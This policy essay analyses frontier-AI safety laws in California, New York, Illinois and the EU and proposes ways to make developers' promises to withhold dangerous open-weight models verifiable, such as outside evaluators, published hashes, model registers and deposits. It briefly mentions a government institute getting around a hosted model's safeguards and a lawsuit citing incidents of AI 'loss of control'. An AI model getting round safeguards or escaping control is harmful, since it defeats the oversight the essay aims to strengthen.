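California was the first American state to pass a law on the safety of the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers". Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the law's definitions. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so the law covers publishing weights. Handing a model over mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment,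 so a developer can give the weights to outside testers before publishing them.

*California § 22757.12* (2025), as published by Counsel Stack, requires each such developer to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and reviews them before deploying a model. The section doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model or require a framework to include a threshold for withholding one, but a company that writes such a threshold must follow it.

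The law could encourage companies to weaken their commitments. A company that promises never to publish a high-risk model can break the law by publishing one, while a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can hardly be in breach. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise. Meta and Anthropic both loosened their rules within four months of the law taking effect, although Anthropic gave other reasons.

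The developer can also change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Meta didn't explain why "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", which might therefore interest a regulator if Meta gave no justification elsewhere. The 30-day period is a further problem for open weights because a company could amend its rule, publish a model under the new version the next day, and explain the change a month later. A court might hold that the published version still applied in the meantime, but the section doesn't settle this.

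SB 53 sets a stricter deadline for test results. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement before or when it deploys a model. Meta dated its safety report on Muse Spark 20 days after the launch. If Meta used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, the report came too late to satisfy this duty on its own, though another document published on launch day could have done so. Outsiders can apply the same test to Muse Spark Open, and it is more definite than asking whether Meta has been reasonably prompt.

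The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators can therefore still look for a high rating that a company hid from the public.

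The law's definition of catastrophic risk addresses one of the problems of marginal risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if that information comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can't use the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous answer.

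Small models are likely to fall below the limit on training operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, Meta would have had to train the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer on more than 550 trillion tokens to pass the limit. The model almost certainly falls below it, unless Meta made it by modifying a much larger model, whose training would then count.

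A developer that breaks its framework, makes a forbidden statement or fails to publish a required document can be fined at most $1 million per violation, as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) shows. A bill analysis from the California Legislature says amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million. The penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with less revenue that trains a model above the limit must still publish a basic report and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no fine under this section if it doesn't.

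### New York's abandoned ban and the audits in Illinois

New York enacted a ban on dangerous releases. Under the first version of its RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. That print also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the Attorney General seek an injunction.

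A ban of this kind has a great advantage over a duty to follow one's own framework, because the developer can't amend the ban. Its weakness is the word "unreasonable", which would let a developer argue that a rival's model already posed the same risk, or that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk. A judge would then have to decide between experts, but at least the decision wouldn't be left to the company's own executives.

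The legislature has since repealed that version. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. Developers must publish a framework and comply with it, justify changes within 30 days, and produce a report when they deploy a model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and leaves enforcement of these penalties to the Attorney General.

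New York adds a small office in its Department of Financial Services. From 2027, a large developer can't deploy a model in the state without filing a statement with this office. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, but not test results. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day. The office could become more useful, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets it make rules, including rules about sending it developers' frameworks.

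Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must follow a framework and hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must see unredacted material and report whether the developer has substantially complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

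The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This should make a breach much easier to detect, which matters as much in the incentive test as a larger fine. But the law requires only one audit a year, and none before a release. If a developer publishes weights in February and the auditor reports in December, the public will learn about the breach ten months too late to prevent it. The fines have the same limits as New York's in the version of the bill that passed between the chambers of the Illinois General Assembly, and again only the Attorney General can seek them.

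### When a broken promise is a deceptive claim

American consumer-protection law might also apply, because it forbids companies to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban, and state attorneys general enforce similar laws. To prove deception, the FTC generally must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. New York's AI law does not change these powers, because its duties are in addition to those under other laws (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

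Suppose a company advertises that it never publishes a model above its safety threshold, then publishes one. A bank that chose the company's products for that reason could say that the advertisement misled it. The case is harder if the promise appears only in a long policy document that few customers have read, and harder still if the company amended the document before publishing the model. The people most at risk from a dangerous model are usually not customers, and they made no decision based on the promise.

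Meta has already faced a large penalty under this kind of law. In 2012 the FTC finalised a settlement with Facebook, as Meta was then called, over claims that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. That is more than three times the loss needed in the invented example, but the penalty came seven years after the settlement and punished the breach of an order. A first deceptive claim usually leads to an order without a large fine. The 2012 order also concerned privacy rather than the release of AI models.

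### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over a release than the American state laws do. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, but exempts some open-source developers. Constantin explains that the exemption ends once a model counts as carrying systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The exemption also requires a licence without restrictions on commercial use or thresholds for users. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a revenue threshold, so the model would probably not qualify even if its risk were low.

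As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's cutoff. The developer must assess and reduce the risk, whatever its own framework says. The European Commission can evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, though the Act doesn't automatically forbid releasing a model that fails some threshold. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

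A code of practice spells out how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is close to a promise to withhold. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way, but it hasn't accepted the code's condition for release.

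| Law | Does it forbid a dangerous release? | Must a developer keep its own rule? | Who enforces it, and from when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, until it amends the rule | Attorney General, from 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No, although the first version did | Yes, until it amends the rule | Attorney General, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, until it amends the rule, with a yearly audit | Attorney General, from 1 January 2028 for these duties |
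| US consumer-protection law | No | Only if breaking the rule makes a claim deceptive | FTC and state attorneys general, already in force |
| EU AI Act | Not automatically, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Not in itself | European Commission, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

Civil actions by California's Attorney General are the first place to look for evidence that a state has punished a developer for breaking its framework. New York and Illinois can't have done so in 2026, because the duties their laws impose on developers had not begun. An inquiry that ends in a private warning may leave no public record, so a lack of lawsuits wouldn't prove that every developer had complied.

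### A release above the developer's own threshold

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $50 billion has promised in its framework never to publish the weights of a model it rates high-risk. Its testers give a new model that rating, but the company publishes the weights anyway. As in the earlier example, the gain is $500 million, the harm to the company itself is $50 million and the chance of detection is 30 per cent.

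Before the release, the authorities would probably not know about the rating. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these don't have to cover the risk of publishing weights. An employee could warn the Attorney General but might not, even though SB 53 protects some employees who do. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

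Even an Attorney General who knew about the rating could do little to stop the release. SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to comply with its framework, and the company hasn't failed to comply until it publishes the model. The penalty section provides only for a fine, though an official could call the company, threaten a lawsuit or seek an injunction under some other law. The European Commission has a better chance of stopping the release because it can ask for a restriction based on the model's risk, but it would still need to learn about the danger and finish its work in time.

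On release day, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. If it reports the high rating, it supplies the evidence that it broke its own rule. If it describes the rating as moderate, it adds a misleading statement to the original violation. It could avoid both problems by amending the framework before release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. It would then have broken no rule that the state laws could punish, provided that it followed the amended framework and described the risk truthfully.

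After the release, the authorities can investigate and seek fines. The Commission can also ask the company to withdraw the model, but that won't recall existing copies. If someone used the model to cause a catastrophe, New York and Illinois law would require the developer to report it within 72 hours. Neither state's AI law lets victims sue over a violation, though they could still try to sue under other laws. New York's law leaves the developer free to argue that someone else was responsible, and an open-weight developer would surely point to whoever removed the safeguards.

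We can add up the fines under harsh assumptions. We assume that the developer commits three violations, by breaking its framework, making a misleading statement about compliance and publishing a deficient report. We also assume that each state imposes the maximum fine and that New York and Illinois treat the second and third violations as repeat offences.

| Authority | Calculation | Maximum fine |
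|---|---|---|
| California | 3 × $1 million | $3 million |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million + 2 × $3 million | $7 million |
| Illinois, from 2028 | $1 million + 2 × $3 million | $7 million |
| European Union | 3 per cent of $50 billion | $1.5 billion |

The three states together could fine the company $17 million, about 1 per cent of the $1.5 billion the example requires. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $5.1 million, while the release brings in $500 million. Even if detection were certain, the loss would have to exceed $450 million. For a release in 2026, only California's $3 million fine would apply.

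The states could try to count more violations, for instance one for each day that the weights stay online, but their penalty sections don't provide for daily fines for a broken framework. A federal bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At the maximum rate, three continuing violations would take 500 days to cost $1.5 billion. The company could stop the fines much sooner by taking down its download page, but thousands of people might already have copies by then.

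The maximum European fine just reaches the required loss for a company of this size and would exceed it for a larger one. But the Commission would be fining the company for violating the AI Act, and a developer can break its own framework without violating the Act. The developer might persuade the Commission that its threshold was stricter than the Act required. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum, so a company would expect to pay less.

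These figures leave out lost customers, departing staff and damages awarded to victims, any of which could cost far more than a state fine. They also apply only to a company that cares about nothing but money. Some executives would not want to break the law however small the fine, and a public lawsuit would embarrass a company that wants government contracts. Still, the fines alone would give a large developer almost no financial reason to withhold a profitable model.

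The penalties are even less of a threat to a developer based in China. A court could order it to pay, but collecting the money would be difficult if it had few assets in the United States. California's definitions have no exception for foreign companies, though, and New York's law covers any frontier model deployed or operating in the state, including one that someone there has downloaded. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so it would have to publish a framework if it trained a model above the computing limit. A smaller laboratory may have too little revenue for the penalties to apply.

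European law and the FTC can also reach foreign companies, with the same difficulty in collecting penalties. But most Chinese developers have published no threshold they could break, so laws that make companies keep their own rules can only require these developers to write some. Officials in Beijing have much more influence over what these companies publish.

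## Making a commitment to withhold verifiable

State fines would have had little effect on the hypothetical developer that published a model above its own threshold. The breach would also have been hard to prove, because the company kept the decisive rating in its own files. Only legislators can raise the fines, but a developer that wants people to believe its promise to withhold a model can let outsiders inspect its files at any time.

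*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general approach. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. "We will publish no file that our outside evaluator has rated high-risk" meets this definition because the evaluator's report and the download page together could show a breach, whereas no evidence could refute "We take safety seriously."

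The verification tools Brundage and colleagues describe include outside audits, audit trails that record how a company built and deployed a system, and precise measurement of computing power. They expect these tools to produce better evidence, but not certainty. They also warn that verification is not enough unless developers' incentives match the public interest.

For a promise to withhold weights, an outsider must be able to establish five things:

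- The developer fixed the threshold before it knew the results.
- The tests were good enough to find the danger.
- The released weights are the ones that the evaluator tested.
- The decision followed the rule.
- The developer released no model over the threshold under another name or rating.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A developer can publish its threshold with a date and deposit a copy with an outside archive, so that outsiders can check whether the threshold came before the first test result. To loosen the threshold later, the developer publishes the new wording and waits 90 days before using it. Any model already in safety testing stays under the old wording. A stricter threshold takes effect at once.

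Meta launched Muse Spark one day after the date on its revised framework. If revisions had to wait 90 days before taking effect, Meta's 2025 rules would still have applied to the launch.

A developer can get around a waiting period by acting early, because its researchers can often roughly predict what a model will be able to do months before the formal tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a promise that Anthropic changed long before it came due. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time its models reached the third. It revised the system in October 2024. When a model triggered the third level in May 2025, the policy had general capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning signs. A 90-day wait would not have prevented this, but a duty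 to announce every loosened promise prominently might have helped, since Anthropic discussed the change only in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives the best argument against slow amendment. He compares these commitments to an early version of a product, which a company should release, try out and keep improving. On this view, a company that can't revise its rules quickly will be stuck with bad ones. But most of what he wants is still possible if the wait applies only to changes that loosen the rules. If a threshold turns out to be plainly mistaken, the developer could shorten the wait with the evaluator's written consent.

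### Evaluators who can test and publish

An outsider has to run some tests to judge whether the developer's were adequate. Before an open release, the developer gives an evaluator the final weights, details of the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. The evaluator repeats some of the developer's tests, adds its own, does worst-case fine-tuning and compares the results with the threshold. It then publishes its findings and lists anything it asked for but didn't get.

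The result shows whether someone with no stake in the release looked hard for the danger and found it, but it can't show that a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators unusually deep access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's first step was for each company to host embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company followed its stated practices. Anthropic committed to this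 step, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

More than 100 researchers and others soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board and protection from retaliation. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

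Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The resulting terms, described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, vary widely.

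| Evaluator and host | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
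| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions; it may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and tests of their behaviour | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the September pledge. Thezvi concludes that OpenAI's terms fall well short, and notes that none of its four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which is the check that a promise to withhold a model depends on. The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often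 approve the members of a team and choose which staff they talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the agreements, also notes the limits on whom assessors can talk to.

Anthropic's arrangement also has a gap, because SecureBio can't publish without approval even though it covers biological risk, where a mistaken release could do the most lasting harm. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

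Meta doesn't appear to have matched the September pledges. It and Nvidia, which also publishes weights, signed the White House accord of 29 September, in which companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That is much vaguer than a promise of employee-level access and a right to publish. No Chinese company signed the accord. OpenAI has also published weights, but its first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and none is a test before an open release.

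### Tying the tested file to the released one

Good tests are of little use if the developer releases a different version from the one tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the safeguards on a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

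This problem is easier to solve for open weights, because the download contains the whole product. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, while changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The check takes four steps:

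1. The developer freezes the weights and publishes their hash.
2. The evaluator computes the hash of the copy it received and prints it in its report.
3. The developer publishes the weights.
4. Anyone who downloads them computes the hash again and compares all three strings.

At a gigabyte per second, hashing the 1.4 terabytes of a compressed Kimi K3 would take about 23 minutes. A match proves that the files are identical, but not that the evaluator tested the model well or without a filter around it. Harmless changes, such as compressing the weights to run on smaller machines, also alter the hash. The developer therefore has to list a hash for every version it publishes, and the evaluator has to test each version or watch the developer make it.

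A developer can also use a hash to commit to a document it can't safely publish. Meta, for example, keeps the details of its threat scenarios secret. If it published a hash of the document containing them before testing a model, it could later show the document to an evaluator, who could confirm that it hadn't changed. If the hashed text is just "high" or "moderate", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer has to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep that number secret until it reveals the text.

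### A notice, a hold and a veto

To show that a decision followed the rule, a developer has to leave time between the test results and the release. It could announce its plan 30 days before publication, together with the hash and the proposed risk rating, and leave the weights unchanged until then. If the evaluator objects, the developer must answer in writing before releasing the model. The dated notice, objection and answer then show whether the evidence came before the decision and whether anyone overruled it.

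During a hold, the developer can offer hosted access so customers needn't wait for the model. Casper and colleagues say partial access also lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. A hold achieves little if the evaluator has no staff to make use of the time, or if the company has already promised customers a date, as Meta had with Muse Spark 1.2.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". A company can create such a requirement by giving a veto over release to a small panel outside the product team, most of whose members it doesn't employ. The panel receives the evaluator's report directly and votes before the hold ends. If it doesn't vote, the company can't release the model. The company can also set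 up its publishing account so that an upload needs a panel member's approval.

The signed vote shows who approved the release and on what evidence, but it is little evidence of the panel's independence if the chief executive can replace the panel after an unwelcome vote. Meta's plan to have independent directors review whether each model meets its safety criteria could become a veto of this kind if the directors can refuse to approve a release and Zuckerberg can't easily remove them.

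### Models under another name

A developer could respect every hold and veto and still publish a dangerous model as a minor update. It could also withhold a large model and publish a smaller one trained on the large model's answers. To rule this out, the developer can keep a register of every model above a modest size, adding each one when its training begins. Each entry gives the model's parents, hash, rating and present use, and the hash of the previous entry. If the developer publishes the newest hash every month, it can't quietly delete or change an old entry, because the later hashes would stop matching.

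The register proves only that nobody has altered the entries. The evaluator looks for missing entries by comparing the register with the company's computing records. If the company's chips ran for 100 million hours in a year and the registered models account for 88 million, the company has to explain the other 12 million. As a first step towards checks like this, Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that laboratories try measuring in detail the computing power used by a single project. The comparison will miss a model trained on rented chips that the records leave out, or a short retraining run that uses very little computing power. After a release, researchers can also look for signs that one model was derived from another, although Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

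Employees may know about a model that appears in no record. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an evaluator learns less from employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to it.

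A developer can protect such reports by stating in employment contracts that staff may disclose a model's rating or test results to the evaluator or a regulator. The evaluator should also be able to interview employees alone. Meta's planned procedure is weaker because the reports end up with the officials who approve releases. Even with good protection, everyone in a team of six may guess who complained, and a lack of complaints doesn't prove that there was nothing to report.

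### Putting money behind the promise

The buyer in Schelling's example made his offer credible by betting against himself. A developer could do the same by depositing money with a trustee under a contract that forbids publishing any file whose hash the evaluator hasn't cleared. An arbitrator would settle disputes, and if the developer lost, the trustee would pay the deposit to public-health bodies.

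Evaluators and registers reduce the deposit needed. In the hypothetical incentive example, a loss of just over $500 million was enough once the chance of detection reached 90 per cent. The developer still owns the deposit as long as it keeps its promise. If the money earns three percentage points less than it would elsewhere, a $500 million deposit costs the developer $15 million a year.

The deposit shows that breaking the promise would be expensive, which no audit can do. But Schelling's warning applies, because the developer and the trustee might agree to cancel the contract. The evaluator and the public-health bodies should therefore have a right to enforce it. The contract also needs careful drafting, because courts in some countries refuse to enforce payments that look like punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss. Even then, a company that expects to earn $2 billion from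 a release may accept losing the deposit and release the model anyway.

### Safe, lenient or silent

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model, but not when it decides to withhold one. If a developer never reports a model over its threshold, it may never have built one, it may have built one and rated it too low, or it may have rated one over the threshold and told nobody. In the last case, the developer may be keeping its promise, but nobody can give it credit for doing so.

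CFG, a European think tank, gives an example in *Beyond the binary*. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 soon after its first framework, but it published no assessment of the model against that framework, which didn't require one. Outsiders could test the weights to check whether Meta had been lenient, but they couldn't find out what rating Meta had given the model or whether it had withheld a more dangerous model.

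Meta promises preparedness reports only for models it releases. It may give the authorities a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Only records from inside the company can tell the three kinds of developer apart.

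| Record | Safe | Lenient | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | No model over the threshold | No model over the threshold | No model over the threshold |
| Raw test results beside each rating | Low scores, low ratings | High scores, low ratings | A high rating that the public never saw |
| Outside retests of models rated low | Confirm the ratings | Find some ratings too low | Confirm the ratings of the models supplied |
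| Minutes of release decisions | No serious objections | Managers overrule worried testers | A release cancelled or approved despite a high rating |
| Computing records | Match the register | Match the register | May reveal a model missing from the register |

The evaluator can find lenient ratings without retesting every model. Suppose a developer has rated 20 models below its threshold and four of them belong above it. If the evaluator retests five at random, it has a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four. With ten, the chance is 96 per cent. Models that the developer left out of the register are harder to detect, because random retests can't find them and the evaluator has to rely more on computing records and employees.

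The public needs less detail. Twice a year, a developer could publish a statement, signed by the evaluator, of how many models it has tested, how many fell at each risk level and how many at each level it has released. An entry such as "one model above the threshold, not released" would be far better evidence of restraint than a record showing no models above the threshold.

Courts may want the full records too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's Attorney General claimed the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge in a lawsuit can order a company to hand over records only if the company kept them.

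### Objections

Small developers can reasonably complain about the cost. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and few companies could accommodate six resident evaluators. But dating a threshold, hashing files and keeping a register cost very little. The expensive tests could begin only when a cheap screening test puts a model near the threshold, and several small developers could share an evaluator. The deposit could be a percentage of revenue.

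Companies also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the laboratories discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But the same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. A developer of open weights has a weaker case for secrecy than Anthropic, which keeps its model architecture from METR. Nobody can run downloaded weights without knowing the architecture, so a developer that plans to publish a model will have to reveal its architecture anyway. The developer may still want to protect its training data and methods, but the evaluator can inspect those on the company's premises.

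It is harder to stop developers from influencing their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. These ties seem to conflict with the evaluators' open letter. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. One remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes Anthropic's own legislative proposal for a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Until something like that exists, a developer can appoint two evaluators and let both publish their disagreements.

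Some findings are too dangerous to publish. A detailed account of what a model can do with a pathogen could help an attacker, and thieves who learn that a company has such a model know where to look. The evaluator can publish the rating, the general kind of danger and whether the company followed its rule, while keeping the test tasks and answers confidential. A company with a dangerous model may also need a few weeks to improve its security before it publishes the rating. It shouldn't get much longer, because outsiders couldn't tell an indefinite delay from a decision not to publish.

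### Promises that depend on rivals

The remaining objection is that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't join. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. The invented payoffs below, in millions of dollars, show why two developers might both publish a dangerous model even though each would prefer that neither did. Each cell lists developer A's payoff first.

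| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0, 0 | −400, +300 |
| A releases | +300, −400 | −100, −100 |

Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B, so both release and lose $100 million. Suppose each instead promises to withhold for as long as the other does. If each can see a release and respond quickly, neither can expect to release alone for long. The choice is then between both withholding and both releasing, and withholding is better for both.

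*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a broader commitment, in which all frontier developers would pause certain research and development when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such a pause is hard to verify because training happens in private. Releases of weights are much easier to verify, since one developer's testers can download another's model, retrain it and test it on their own set of dangerous tasks. Meta already tests comparable models and reports the results. Competition law may still be an obstacle, because rivals who agree to keep products off the market can look like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

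The condition has to be narrow, or one careless company can free all the others from their promises. CFG notes that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible high risk of chemical, biological and similar weapons from its closed model Opus 4, while DeepSeek's open R1 beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure that risk. A sound condition would free a developer from its promise only when an evaluator confirms that a retrained copy of a rival's public model matches the withheld model on the same dangerous tasks. The exemption would cover only that kind of danger and that level of ability.

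A conditional promise protects the public less than an unconditional one that the developer keeps. But it may last longer, because a company under pressure has less reason to delete it. It is a reasonable choice for cyber risk, where defenders can often respond quickly, but an unconditional promise is better for biological weapons, where they can't.

### A model clause

A clause for biological and chemical risks could read as follows, with the dangerous tasks listed in a sealed annex:

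> We will not publish the weights of any model, including one derived from another, unless our outside evaluator has ruled out that a retrained copy raises novices' success on any Annex A task by ten percentage points or more, compared with novices without AI. The evaluator will receive the final weights at least 60 days before publication and may publish its conclusions. We may not dismiss it for its findings. We will release only files whose hashes it has cleared. A panel with a majority of outside members must also approve each release in writing. Every six months we will publish the number of models at each rating, including unreleased ones. Any change that loosens this clause will take effect after 180 days and will never cover a model already in training. This clause applies regardless of what other developers release. If an arbitrator finds a breach, the trustee will pay our $500 million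 deposit to public-health bodies.

The six questions that exposed the gaps in Meta's text find some here as well.

| Question | Answer in the clause | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Failure to rule out a gain of ten percentage points | Easy tasks in the annex would make it meaningless |
| Baseline | Novices without AI | It can block a model that adds nothing to what is already public |
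| Who decides | The evaluator and the panel must both agree | The company still appoints them |
| What must follow | No publication of weights | Hosting remains possible, and thieves could still copy the weights |
| Amendment | A 180-day wait, with models in training exempt | The company can loosen the rule before it starts the next model |
| Models and risks covered | Every model, including derived ones | It leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control |

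The trigger would be the most expensive part to apply. If 10 per cent of novices in a trial succeed without AI and 15 per cent succeed with the model, the measured gain is only five points, but the true gain could be larger. To rule out a gain of ten points with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator needs about 235 people in each group. A laboratory trial of that size would take much longer than 60 days, so the evaluator would have to start with an unfinished version of the model or use written tasks, which are weaker evidence of what people could do in a laboratory. If the evaluator can't reach a conclusion in time, the weights stay private under the clause, so the developer has a good reason to pay for a large trial and start it early.

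The most serious weakness is that the developer can appoint the evaluator and the panel, because a lenient evaluator could clear a dangerous model without anyone breaking the clause. The developer could reduce this risk by letting an outside body choose the evaluator and by giving panel members fixed terms. It should also write whistleblower protection into its employment contracts, so that staff could enforce it themselves.
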